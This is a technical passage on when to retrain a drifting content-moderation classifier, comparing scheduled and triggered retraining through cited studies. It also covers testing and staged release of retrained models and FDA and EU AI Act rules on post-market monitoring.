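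A fixed threshold is therefore a good approximation if decline is gradual, a new model always reaches about the same accuracy, and costs and traffic are fairly stable. It fails when the attainable accuracy changes. In the example of the short replies, following it would mean retraining every week without any benefit.

A 90% threshold also fails when accuracy falls suddenly and stays low. If accuracy drops to 92% and stays there, the threshold never triggers retraining, even though a new model that restored 94% would save $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. After such a fall, retraining is worth its cost if the accuracy gap multiplied by the number of weeks it would last exceeds α. Even a gap of 0.4 points is worth closing if it would last a year, but a gap that would last two weeks has to exceed 8.6 points.

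Setting the limit equal to the cost of retraining is another mistake. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested a rule that retrains only when the staleness cost of a single batch reaches the cost of retraining. Under this rule, the moderation team would wait for a gap of 17 points. On all nine of their datasets, the rule retrained less often than the best schedule, and on eight it cost more than CARA's threshold variant.

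The full price of retraining does make sense as a limit on the accumulated loss, which is the cost of the errors a fresh model would have avoided since the last training. At the best interval in the formula above, this loss equals the price of one retraining, whatever the speed of drift. A team that tracks the loss doesn't need to know d, but it does need to estimate how accurate a fresh model would be. After a sudden four-point fall in accuracy, a team following this rule would wait 30 days and lose $60,000 before retraining. If it can already tell that the fall will last, it should retrain immediately.

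An alert at 90% is a reasonable time for the moderation team to calculate the break-even time. The team should also calculate it every quarter, even without an alert, using a cheap trial model, because retraining may be worthwhile while accuracy is still above the floor.

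## How threshold triggers compare with fixed schedules

A team can use a break-even calculation to decide whether to retrain today. Most teams also want a standing rule. The two common ones are a fixed schedule and a threshold trigger, which starts retraining when measured accuracy falls below a set level.

With a fixed schedule, the team can book computing time and testers months ahead, and an unlucky labelled sample can't trigger a retraining. The team needs labels to train the new model but not to decide when to start. However, the retraining dates don't depend on accuracy. If the moderation team retrains every 13 weeks and accuracy drops overnight from 94% to 88%, the next retraining starts about 45 days later on average, and by then the drop has caused about 273,000 extra errors. In a year without drift, the team spends $240,000 on four retrainings at $60,000 each, with no benefit.

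With a trigger, the team pays for retraining only after measured accuracy has fallen. The p-chart would detect the same drop after about 18 days and 108,000 extra errors. But a trigger depends on timely labels and a well-chosen threshold. If it starts retraining automatically, every false alarm costs $60,000.

### A comparison over 3,933 runs

In August 2026, *When to Retrain* compared the two rules in 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a classifier made predictions for a stream of cases, one at a time, and received the correct answer immediately after each. The synthetic streams had 10,000 cases with ten numerical inputs. Two real datasets supplied streams of 50,000 cases: network traffic that was harmless or malicious, and loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on.

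Halfway through each stream, the relation between inputs and answers changed. In the synthetic streams, the change was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, switching between the old and new relations every 1,000 cases. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The retraining latency was 11, 105 or 520 cases in the main runs and 3 or 2,050 cases in additional runs.

The study tested three policies against never retraining:

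- The schedule spread the allowed retrainings evenly over the stream.
- The error threshold retrained when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded a limit, which was 27% for the synthetic data.
- The third policy retrained when ADWIN, the adaptive-window detector, found a change in the error rate.

For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, these were the average accuracies after the change on synthetic data:

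| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat the error threshold by 8.6 points under abrupt drift and 9.8 under gradual drift, and both differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under recurring drift the error threshold did better by 4.1 points, but that difference was not significant after the correction (p = 0.14). A trigger tends to start retraining soon after a recurring switch, while scheduled retraining coincides with one only by chance.

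The schedule also did best on both real datasets. On network traffic with an abrupt change, it averaged 88.4%, compared with 78.0% for the error threshold and 61.8% for ADWIN. On loans, the averages were closer, at 70.4% for the schedule, 66.7% for the error threshold and 69.2% for ADWIN. Each real dataset supplied only three different streams, too few for a reliable significance test.

### Wasted retrainings

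The error threshold did badly because it used up its retrainings before the change. With an abrupt change and the shortest of the main latencies, it retrained 11.7 times on average before the change and never afterwards. The average number of retrainings allowed was also 11.7, so nearly every run had none left when the change came. Its accuracy after the change was 49.3%, about the same as with no retraining at all.

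This was to be expected from the threshold. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and over 200 cases its standard error is

√(0.238 × 0.762 / 200) = 3.0 points.

The 27% limit is therefore only about one standard error above normal. At normal accuracy, roughly one window in eight exceeds it, and the 5,000 cases before the change contain 25 separate windows. The policy also checked after every case, which adds chances of a false alarm. As described, it did not clear the window after a retraining. When a new model went live 11 cases after the trigger, the window still held 189 of the results that had caused the retraining, so the trigger could fire again at once.

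The study chose the 27% limit by trying five values on an abrupt change and allowing at most one false alarm. That was too little data to set the limit reliably. In an early phase, all five retrainings were used up before the change in two of the three streams, and after it in the third.

The moderation team's p-chart alerts at about three standard errors, which here would be a limit of about 33%. The frozen model's error rate rose to 51% after the abrupt change, so the 200-case average would have passed 33% within about 70 cases. The higher limit would have added little delay and prevented most of the false alarms.

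By contrast, ADWIN used only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift, because a slow rise in errors never produces a sharp difference between older and newer results.

The study's design also favoured the schedule because it gave no credit for unused retrainings, and a trigger's main advantage is that it can save money by retraining less often. Under gradual drift, the schedule retrained roughly seven more times than ADWIN and made about 800 fewer errors in the 5,000 cases after the change. If one retraining costs more than about 100 errors do, ADWIN was the cheaper policy despite its much lower accuracy.

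The choice of data also excluded the trigger's best case. The study rejected three of five candidate real datasets, two of them because they contained no harmful change. In one of those two, a set of card transactions, 190 of 428 inputs had shifted but the model did not get consistently worse. Retraining on a schedule would have gained little there, but the trigger might not have saved money either. Fraud was rare in those transactions and the error rate was volatile, and ADWIN used up its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

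### Retraining latency and the queue

How long retraining takes matters under either rule. Suppose the moderation classifier loses 0.47 points a week and retraining takes three weeks. Accuracy falls by another 1.4 points in that time, so to stay above 90% the team has to start retraining when accuracy is at about 91.4%, or earlier to allow for the label delay.

With steady decline, a schedule with interval τ and latency L loses on average

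d(L + τ/2)

points of accuracy, where d is the weekly decline. Latency adds dL at any interval. It makes the service worse but does not change which interval is cheapest, as long as that interval is longer than the latency.

If the latency is longer than the interval, a queue forms. In *When to Retrain*, no retraining could start while another was in progress. With 20 retrainings in 10,000 cases, one was due every 500 cases, but at the longest of the main latencies each took 520. Every second one was therefore skipped, and the 20 retrainings became about ten. The actual interval under this rule is

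τ × ⌈L/τ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A team with a four-week schedule and a five-week latency would get a new model only every eight weeks.

Most of that loss comes from the rule for skipped retrainings. If the team started each retraining as soon as the last one finished, it would get a new model every five weeks. In the simulation, the same change would have allowed about 19 retrainings instead of ten.

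Between the shortest and longest of the main latencies, the schedule lost less than one point of accuracy under abrupt and gradual drift, and 4.9 points under recurring drift. The error threshold gained 22.4 points under abrupt drift, rising from 49.3% to 71.7%. Because retraining was slow, the trigger could not use up its allowance on false alarms, so it still had 4.2 retrainings on average after the change. Its accuracy of 71.7% was slightly better than the schedule's overall average of 70.3%. The schedule's lead of 8.6 points therefore came from runs with short and medium latencies, in which the trigger could fire too often. A minimum wait between retrainings would have had much the same effect as the slow pipeline.

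### Continuous updating

The largest effect in the study came from adjusting the model slightly after every labelled case, as half of the comparisons did. With these updates, accuracy on synthetic data after the change was between 77.1% and 77.4% under all four policies, including never retraining. Without them, accuracy averaged 65.8% even with scheduled retraining.

With continuous updates, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a practical difference, compared with 44 without them. The study defined a practical difference as more than two points of accuracy and more than half a standard deviation. Latency also no longer mattered with continuous updates, as accuracy with the schedule was 77.0% at a latency of 3 cases and 77.2% at 2,050.

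These results depend on having a correct label for every case immediately after the prediction. A synthetic stream supplied 10,000 labels to a linear model with ten inputs. The moderation team would need 25 weeks to collect that many, each label arrives a week late, and the team's neural network has far more parameters. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer occasional batches. It studies models that predict hardware and software failures, where engineers have to investigate each failure before they can label it.

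Neural networks can also forget what they learned earlier when they are updated on new data. Böther et al. (2023) used *Modyn*, a system for retraining models on growing datasets, to repeatedly update a network that recognises landmarks in photographs. Each update made the network better at recognising landmarks common in that year's data but worse at recognising those from earlier years. A continuously updated moderation network could similarly forget how to recognise a kind of abuse that had been absent for a few months. If a data feed broke, the network would also learn from the faulty data before anyone noticed.

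When labels are plentiful and arrive quickly, as in click prediction, continuous updating is worth testing before putting much effort into triggers. For the moderation team, which gets 400 labels a week, continuous updating is a poor substitute for retraining.

### Better triggers and neural networks

The 3,933 runs used a linear model, so they are weak evidence about neural networks, which take longer to train and may respond differently to a small batch of new data. But the calculations about false alarms and queues apply to any model, as does the remedy of setting the threshold well outside normal variation.

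Böther et al. compared the two approaches on neural networks. They updated a classifier on the yearbook portraits that Holzinger and Colletti also used. These are some of the results:

| Rule | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% |
| Every five years | about 15 | 92.4% |
| Unusually large change in the inputs | 14 | 92.7% |
| Fixed limit on the change in the inputs | 8 | 90.1% |

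At about 15 updates, the better trigger beat the schedule by only 0.3 points. It needed no labels. It compared each measurement of input change with the previous 15 and fired when the new one was in the top 5%, so nobody had to choose a fixed threshold. Like any signal without labels, it can miss concept drift.

Fixed accuracy thresholds worked well on the portraits, but the number of updates could depend heavily on the exact threshold. On a second task, where a small language model sorted the titles of scientific papers into 172 subjects, a 75% threshold caused 154 updates and a 70% threshold only 12. The input-change trigger reached 73.8% accuracy with 30 updates, counting a title as right if its subject was among the model's two best guesses. The 75% threshold was therefore probably close to the highest accuracy the model could reach, so new models kept falling below it.

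A malware study gives limited further support for triggers. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, trained a small neural network to classify Android malware by family. It was 96.7% accurate when they retrained it on every batch of 50 samples and 82.5% accurate when they never retrained it. Retraining only when clusters in the inputs changed gave 94.8% accuracy with 58% fewer retrainings.

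However, they did not test a slower schedule. Retraining on every second or third batch would have saved about as much. They also tuned the models on the test data. They tested each new model on samples from the same batch as its training data, so latency did not affect the results.

Comparing total costs is fairer, because it reflects the retrainings a trigger avoids. In Regol and colleagues' tests, CARA's threshold variant had a lower total cost than its periodic variant on six of seven datasets, by 2% to 18%. The periodic variant's total cost was 5% lower on the small wildlife test, the only one with neural networks.

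In Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues' tests with random forests, retraining only when the inputs changed used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a schedule, though the saving depended heavily on the drift detector. A well-tuned trigger is therefore often somewhat better than a schedule, but a badly tuned one can easily be worse.

### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

A November 2026 study by Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious trigger called RAR, for "retrain, alert, rollback". It retrains only if ADWIN has signalled drift, at least 70% of the labels for the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least five points. If ADWIN signals drift but either of the other conditions fails, RAR sends an alert and keeps the current model. After retraining, RAR tries the new model on live traffic and returns to the old one if the trial goes badly.

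They compared it with six other policies on 13 streams, all based on tables of data. Eight were real and five were real streams with artificial changes. The classifier was a decision tree, and each label arrived 800 cases after the prediction. The score was the number of correct predictions minus the cost of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, with the cost of one error as the unit. Six policies entered the ranking, and the table gives the average rank of four, where 1 is best:

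| Cost of one retraining, in errors | Schedule | ADWIN trigger | RAR | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The schedule retrained every 2,700 cases. When one retraining counted as no worse than one error, the schedule beat the ADWIN trigger on seven streams and lost on six, a much closer result than in *When to Retrain*. It was almost six points more accurate on insect-sensor data with recurring changes, where the earlier study's triggers had done slightly better. But the schedule retrained 167 times on that stream, while the earlier study allowed at most 20. On a stream of poker hands with no known drift, the schedule made 379 useless retrainings and the trigger made none.

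For the moderation team, one retraining costs as much as 120,000 errors, or 1.3% of the decisions it makes in 13 weeks. The same share of a 2,700-case interval is about 36 errors. The team therefore falls between the first two rows, where the schedule and the trigger differ little.

RAR's cautious approach reduced unnecessary retraining but delayed the new model. On a stream with one artificial abrupt change, it retrained twice per run before the change, while the plain ADWIN trigger retrained 17 times. After a change, waiting for labels and then testing the new model took about 6,390 cases, so if the next change came sooner, the new model was already out of date. RAR beat all three alternatives (the schedule, the plain trigger and never retraining) on only four streams, and only when one retraining was counted as equal to a number of errors within a certain range. On one of those streams,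 the range was 41 to 1,013 errors.

Faster labels did not always improve RAR's score. Cutting the label delay from 800 cases to zero raised the score by an average of 1,796 on four streams, but lowered it by 21,179, or about five points of accuracy, on two streams of insect data.

This probably happened because the shorter delay changed when RAR retrained and which new models passed their trials, and one such decision can affect thousands of later predictions. Early labels can't be harmful in themselves, since a policy could always set them aside and act later. Other settings were just as unpredictable. Of 21 changes to RAR's settings, ten had opposite effects on the two groups of streams. Raising the required fall in accuracy to eight points helped slightly on one group and worsened the result by 47,563 on the other. A team therefore has to replay a trigger on its own past data, with its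 own label delay, before relying on it.

### Learning when to retrain

Valli V and Ji's flight-delay study, also from November 2026, used a contextual bandit to decide when to update the model. At each step, the bandit received a summary of recent drift and performance, chose either to wait or to update, and learned only from the result of the action it chose.

For each action a, the program estimates the reward from the situation x and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

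θ_a · x + 0.25 √(xᵀ A_a⁻¹ x).

The vector θ_a contains the learned weights for action a, and the matrix A_a records the situations in which the program has already tried action a. The program chooses the action with the higher total. The reward is the change in performance minus penalties for computing time and updating.

They tested it on 120,000 flights in batches of 200, with a linear model. The results are averages over six runs:

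| Policy | Share of batches with an update | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, every ten batches | 9.9% | 0.172 | 50.9% |
| Drift threshold | 11.5% | 0.155 | 50.0% |
| Bandit | 1.6% | 0.207 | 50.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on late and punctual flights, so guessing gives 50%. The bandit's updates took 88% less computing time than the schedule's. The bandit had a higher F1 than a schedule with about as few updates, so updating less often does not explain the whole difference.

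The F1 figures mean little. About 17.5% of flights were late, so a model that called every flight late would have an F1 of about 0.30, higher than that of any policy in the table. The ten-batch schedule had slightly better balanced accuracy than the bandit.

Delaying the labels by ten batches reduced updates from 9.2 to 8.2 per run and raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.223. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The study shows that the bandit still works when labels are late, but not that it improves the timing of retraining. The drift threshold that worked on flights did not transfer reliably to electricity prices.

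### A schedule with extra retraining

A combined policy retrains the network on a regular schedule and also whenever there is strong evidence of a harmful fall in accuracy. The scheduled retraining deals with declines too small for the trigger to detect, and the trigger shortens the wait after a large fall.

There is little direct evidence for combining a threshold trigger with a fixed schedule. *When to Retrain* leaves the combination to future work. The closest test is in Böther et al., who added a guaranteed update every three years to accuracy triggers on the yearbook portraits, but only during the first 3,500 samples. They did not compare this with a trigger or a schedule alone.

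The moderation team can at least compare the costs. Suppose the schedule retrains every 13 weeks. The trigger fires when the upper confidence limit falls below 90%, which takes about 28 days after a fall to 88%. The combined policy uses the same trigger, but every 13 weeks it trains only a $10,000 trial model and pays the other $50,000 if that model is clearly better. If every retraining restores 94% immediately, these are the approximate yearly costs of retraining and extra errors:

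| What happens during the year | Schedule | Trigger | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays at 94% | $240,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Accuracy falls by 0.2 points a week | $477,000 | $590,000 | $477,000 |
| One sudden fall to 88% | $377,000 | $144,000 | $168,000 |
| One lasting fall to 92% | $286,000 | $182,000 | $136,000 |

The combined policy is never the sole most expensive option, and it costs at most $40,000 more than the cheapest one. Most of its savings over the schedule come from the low cost of the trial. If the team paid for a full retraining every 13 weeks as well as after alerts, a year without drift would again cost $240,000.

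The trigger should start a retraining only after the team has ruled out chance, labelling changes and pipeline faults as causes of the fall in accuracy. After an extra retraining, the team can restart the 13-week count. If an alert arrives during a scheduled retraining whose training data end before the fall began, the new model may be out of date before it goes live. The team should then stop that run and start again once it has enough labels from after the change.

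## Testing and releasing the retrained model

The team first has to choose the training data, whether a schedule or an alert starts the retraining. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues describe two common choices. A sliding window keeps only the newest data, while full-history retraining uses everything collected so far. A window contains fewer labels and may leave out kinds of abuse that have been absent for months. The full history includes those kinds of abuse, but some of its labels may now be wrong.

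### Training data after drift

The best choice of training data depends on what has changed. Suppose the classifier originally learned from 200,000 posts, 6% of which were borderline insults labelled "acceptable". The platform then bans such insults. Over the next 13 weeks, reviewers label 5,200 new posts, including about 312 borderline insults that they mark as violations. If the team trains on all the old and new posts, only 2.5% of the borderline insults in the training data will have the new label, so the network will mostly learn the old rule.

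A sliding window would fix this but discard 188,000 posts whose labels are still right. If the team instead gave each new post 40 times the weight of an old one, the new labels would only just outweigh the old ones on insults, and the effective sample size would drop from about 205,000 to 19,500. Dropping or relabelling the 12,000 outdated posts and keeping the rest would be better. Relabelling all 12,000 by hand would use up 30 weeks' worth of labels, so dropping most of them is more realistic.

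If only the mix of traffic has changed, the old labels are still correct, and the team can reweight the old posts to match the new mix. For example, if the share of non-English posts rises from 20% to 60%, each old non-English post gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each old English post gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The team can train a new network from scratch or fine-tune the current one, continuing to train it from its present weights. Fine-tuning usually takes less compute. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) notes that adapting a model is more efficient than retraining it if drift affects only some regions of the data. But a network fine-tuned on new data alone can lose earlier abilities, as the landmark network of Böther et al. did. Teams usually guard against this by mixing old examples into the new data.

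*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compared the two kinds of training data on neural networks, using 50 to 200 newly labelled cases. On images from a driving dataset, adding the new cases to the original training data beat using the new cases alone in 20 of 32 comparisons. Accuracy improved by an average of 3.7% with the mixture and 1.7% with new cases alone. On Android apps, represented by 10,000 mostly empty yes-or-no features, new cases alone worked better. The moderation team should therefore try both on its own posts.

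Retraining on all traffic can also make the model worse on one part of it, as in Singh and colleagues' study of insurance coverage. The team can check for this by storing labelled posts from earlier elections, campaigns and types of abuse, and using them only for testing.

### Fresh labels for the test

The team can train the new model on the labels it collected for monitoring, but it then needs other labels to test that model. If the team uses the same sample to decide whether to retrain, to train the model and to test it, the measured accuracy can be badly wrong.

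Suppose the old and new models are both 92% accurate and disagree on 6% of posts, with each right on half of those. The p-chart raises an alert when the old model makes 39 or more errors in 400. In weeks when that happens by chance, the old model makes about 41 errors on average, so its measured accuracy is just under 90%. On the same 400 posts, an average of 15.5 are classified correctly only by the new model and 11.7 only by the old model. The new model appears almost one point better because the comparison was triggered by a week in which the old model happened to make more errors than usual.

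Training on the sample adds a much larger bias. A network can memorise its training examples, so the new model might get 99% of these 400 posts right while still being only 92% accurate on other traffic. The team would then report a gain of about nine points even though retraining had not improved accuracy on other traffic.

Choosing between candidates on the test sample causes a smaller bias. Suppose the team trains ten equally accurate models, and each pair disagrees on 6% of posts. If it picks the model that scores highest on 400 labels, that score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) describes a method of choosing a model that, on a set of sentence pairs, needed 72% to 75% fewer labels than the best competing method to find a model close to the best one. The team should still test the chosen model on labels it didn't use to make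 the choice.

A simple order of use avoids all three biases:

1. The team trains on labels from weeks that have already passed.
2. It runs the finished model on the following weeks' traffic, beside the old one. The new weekly labels then serve to monitor the old model and test the new one, since neither has trained on them.
3. After the release decision, these labels can join the next training set.

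If near-copies of a spam post appear in both the training and test data, the new model may classify the test copy correctly without having learned anything general. To measure how the model handles new material, the team should remove near-copies of training posts from the test data, or report the results for copies and new posts separately.

### Comparing the models on the same posts

The team runs both models on the same labelled posts and counts two kinds of disagreement:

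- b is the number of posts that the old model got right and the new model got wrong.
- c is the number that the old model got wrong and the new model got right.

The estimated gain in accuracy on n random posts is (c − b)/n. Posts on which both models are right, or both wrong, don't affect it. If the models are equally accurate, each post counted in b or c is like a coin toss. McNemar's test, from 1947, checks whether the split is too uneven for that:

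χ² = (c − b)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time if the models were equally good. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact binomial calculation is safer.

Suppose the old model is 90% accurate, the new one is 92% accurate, and they disagree on 6% of posts. The classifier has only two possible answers, so exactly one model is right on each of these posts, and the new model is right on two thirds of them. A weekly sample of 400 contains about 24 disagreements, typically split 16 to 8. This gives χ² = (16 − 8)²/24 = 2.7, which is too small to show which model is more accurate.

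But the team can find disagreements without any labels, by running both models on all 700,000 posts. It draws 90 at random from the week's 42,000 disagreements and sends only those to reviewers. If the new model is right on 60 and the old one on 30, then

χ² = 30² / 90 = 10.

A split this uneven would occur in only about 0.2% of samples if the models were equally good. The estimated gain is 6% × (60 − 30)/90 = 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 3.2. These are the labels needed for the same precision:

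| Design | Labels |
|---|---|
| Only posts on which the models disagree | 90 |
| One random sample for both models | about 1,700 |
| A separate random sample for each model | about 9,200 |

The team can't tell from the 90 labelled posts whether either model is above the 90% floor, because those posts include none that both models got wrong. It still needs its weekly random sample for that.

Disagreements also tend to be hard cases. If reviewers label 20% of them wrongly at random, the expected split narrows from 60–30 to 54–36, and the measured gain falls from 2.0 points to 1.2. Such mistakes make the better model's lead look smaller, but on average they don't reverse it. Reviewers shouldn't see which model gave which answer.

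### Showing that the new model is no worse

Sometimes the team only needs to know that an update does not reduce accuracy, for example when it compresses the network to save computing time. A test that finds no significant difference is not enough, because a small sample would often miss a real loss of accuracy.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two models' accuracies can't differ by more than the rate at which the models disagree. If a compressed model disagrees with the original on 0.3% of posts, it can be at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate. A team that tolerates a loss of one point can release it without labelling any posts. This shortcut rarely helps after harmful drift, because a retrained model that recovers four points of accuracy has to disagree with the old one on at least 4% of posts.

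When the two models disagree more often, the method labels a random sample of the disagreements and updates a confidence sequence for the difference in accuracy. It passes the update once the upper bound on the loss in accuracy is below the tolerance, or reports a regression once the lower bound is above zero. An automatic judge can help choose which disagreements to label, as long as each has a known chance of selection. User complaints can't be used to choose them, because whether a user complains depends on whether the answer was wrong.

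If the team labels only posts on which the old and new models disagree, the number of labels it needs is roughly proportional to ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε is the tolerated loss in accuracy. If it labels random posts instead, the number is roughly proportional to ρ/ε². For an ordinary test at a single time, with ρ = 6% and ε = one percentage point, the team would need about 310 labels on disagreements or 5,100 on random posts to give an equally good new model a 90% chance of passing.

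Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models, including 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models. The method passed 56% of the harmless updates without labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. It detected 98.6% of harmful updates and raised no false alarms. One type of compression lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points while two others had almost no effect, so the type of update is a poor guide to its safety.

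Most pairs differed only in the last part of the network, and the harmless updates had median disagreement rates of at most 0.3%, so the savings would probably be smaller after a full retraining. The guarantee also weakens when traffic changes during the test. Under artificial drift, the intervals missed the average difference in 6% to 16% of streams. Restarting them on recent data reduced this to between 0.01% and 6.5%.

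A guarantee against false verdicts doesn't prevent a slow decline over several updates. Five updates that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points would all pass a one-point tolerance, but the total loss would be 4.5 points. The team should therefore also compare each new model with the original release, or with a fixed minimum accuracy.

### Slices and newly wrong decisions

Slices are much easier to test if the labelled posts are ones on which the two models disagree. A language with 5% of the traffic supplies about 20 posts to a weekly random sample, but around 2,100 disagreements a week if the models disagree on 6% of its posts. With five slices and a 1% false-alarm chance for each, labelling about 130 disagreements per slice gives a 90% chance of detecting a difference when one model is right twice as often as the other on those posts.

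The 30 posts that only the old model got right are also worth reading one by one. They represent 2% of traffic, or 2,000 newly wrong decisions a day. If most concern one language or one kind of threat, the team has found a specific area where the new model is worse despite its overall gain.

A more accurate model can still do more harm. Under the earlier weights, a missed violation counts as five units of harm and a wrong flag as one. If the day's 4,000 newly right decisions are all avoided wrong flags and the 2,000 newly wrong ones are all missed violations, harm increases by a net 6,000 units (10,000 added minus 4,000 avoided). The team should reject this model, or lower the score at which it flags a post and test it again.

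### From a silent trial to full release

In a shadow run, the new model receives a copy of live traffic and the team records its decisions, but only the old model's decisions affect users. The team uses the cases where the two models disagree in the paired test. The run also shows whether the new model is fast enough and receives all its inputs. It can't show how users will respond to the new model's decisions, such as whether they will appeal more often or find new ways to evade the filter.

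The next step is a canary release, in which the new model handles a small share of traffic. Assigning users to it at random is better than starting with one country, because the users of the old and new models are then comparable. Suppose the system makes 100,000 predictions a day, and the new model is only 80% accurate while the old one is 90% accurate. Two days at 5% of traffic would then cause 1,000 extra errors, compared with 20,000 at full release.

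Labels arrive too late to protect users in those first days, so the team also needs signals that don't depend on labels. Suppose the team expects from the shadow run that the new model will flag 13% of posts. At 5,000 posts a day, the daily flag rate should stay within about 1.4 percentage points of 13%, so a larger difference suggests a fault. The team should compare the rate with the shadow run on the same traffic rather than with the old model's rate, because a retrained model is supposed to behave differently.

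The conditions for going back should be fixed before the release. One possible plan is:

| Stage | Share of traffic | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, two weeks | 0% | The new model fails the paired test overall or on a chosen slice |
| Canary, two days | 5% | Inputs are missing, replies are too slow, or the flag rate is off by more than 1.4 points |
| Wider release, ten days | 25% | Appeals rise sharply and reviewers confirm the errors, or the paired test favours the old model |
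| Full release | 100% | The paired test favours the old model |

The two-week shadow run allows one week for sampling and one for labelling. After full release, the old model runs in shadow mode for a few weeks for comparison. The team can go back to the old model if it is right on 54 or more of 90 labelled cases where the two models disagree. That happens in about 4% of checks if the models are equally good, and in about 93% if the new one is two percentage points less accurate. To limit false alarms, the team should plan only one or two checks or use a sequential test.

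A rollback works only if the old model still runs on current inputs, so the team has to keep the model's matching software and settings as well as its weights. A rollback also restores the old model's errors. If the platform banned borderline insults after the old model was trained, the old model will still apply the earlier rule, and the team may have to send those posts to reviewers in the meantime.

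### Resetting the monitor

Most labels that arrive in the first week after release are for the old model's decisions. The team therefore has to record which model made each decision and track the new model's accuracy separately, or the old model's errors may immediately trigger another retraining.

The team can set a provisional baseline from the shadow run, using all the random labels that the new model never trained on. That baseline is slightly optimistic, because the team releases only models that did well in the test. The first four weeks of live labels give a better baseline.

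The control limits then need new values. For a model with 96% accuracy, the p-chart should alert at 28 errors in 400 instead of 39. The CUSUM restarts at zero with a new reference value. The 90% floor stays the same unless the team has a reason to change the accuracy users may expect.

A confidence sequence also restarts. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% over any number of models, the team can give the k-th model a chance of

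5% × 6 / (π²k²),

which is 3.0% for the first, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third. Balachandran uses the same kind of schedule for a series of update tests. Later monitors react only slightly more slowly.

The replay set needs the new model's scores, and any automatic judge needs fresh error rates.

### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device may have to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing a changed version. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency review future changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them.

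Under the December 2024 version, which Baumhardt (2025) discusses in *Small Change*, makers should set out how they will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and deliver updates, and should keep training, tuning and test data separate. Healthcare Dive reports an FDA example in which the maker of an intensive-care alarm plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. A plan for such a device could specify which labels count as new training data, how large the untouched test set must be and which results would block the update.

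The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan limits what the maker may do. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker needs no new submission for changes the plan covers, but a change outside it can require one. Most manufacturers in a review of devices from 2023 to 2025 had no such plan, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper requesting comments on regulating generative AI in devices, including how to monitor it after sale, but the paper creates no new duties.

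### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and must follow a written monitoring plan. Monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The article sets no accuracy threshold, sample size or retraining interval. Content moderation is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so Article 72 probably would not apply to the example classifier.

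The European Union amended the Act in July 2026. The original text told the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The amended text asks for guidance instead, with a template that the recitals call voluntary. These are the relevant dates:

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment is in force |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, which covers Article 72 |
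| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the guidance and template |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification rules and requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as some uses in hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

In December 2026, Article 72 formally applies, but the requirements that its monitoring is meant to check do not yet apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats the monitoring duty as already applicable to AI in some regulated products. Even on that reading, providers have little to measure compliance against until 2028. Most systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August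 2030 to comply.

Retraining can also require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the AI Act's requirements. The merged text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires one after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented don't count. A provider that expects to retrain therefore has good reason, as in the United States, to describe the data, tests and limits before the first release.
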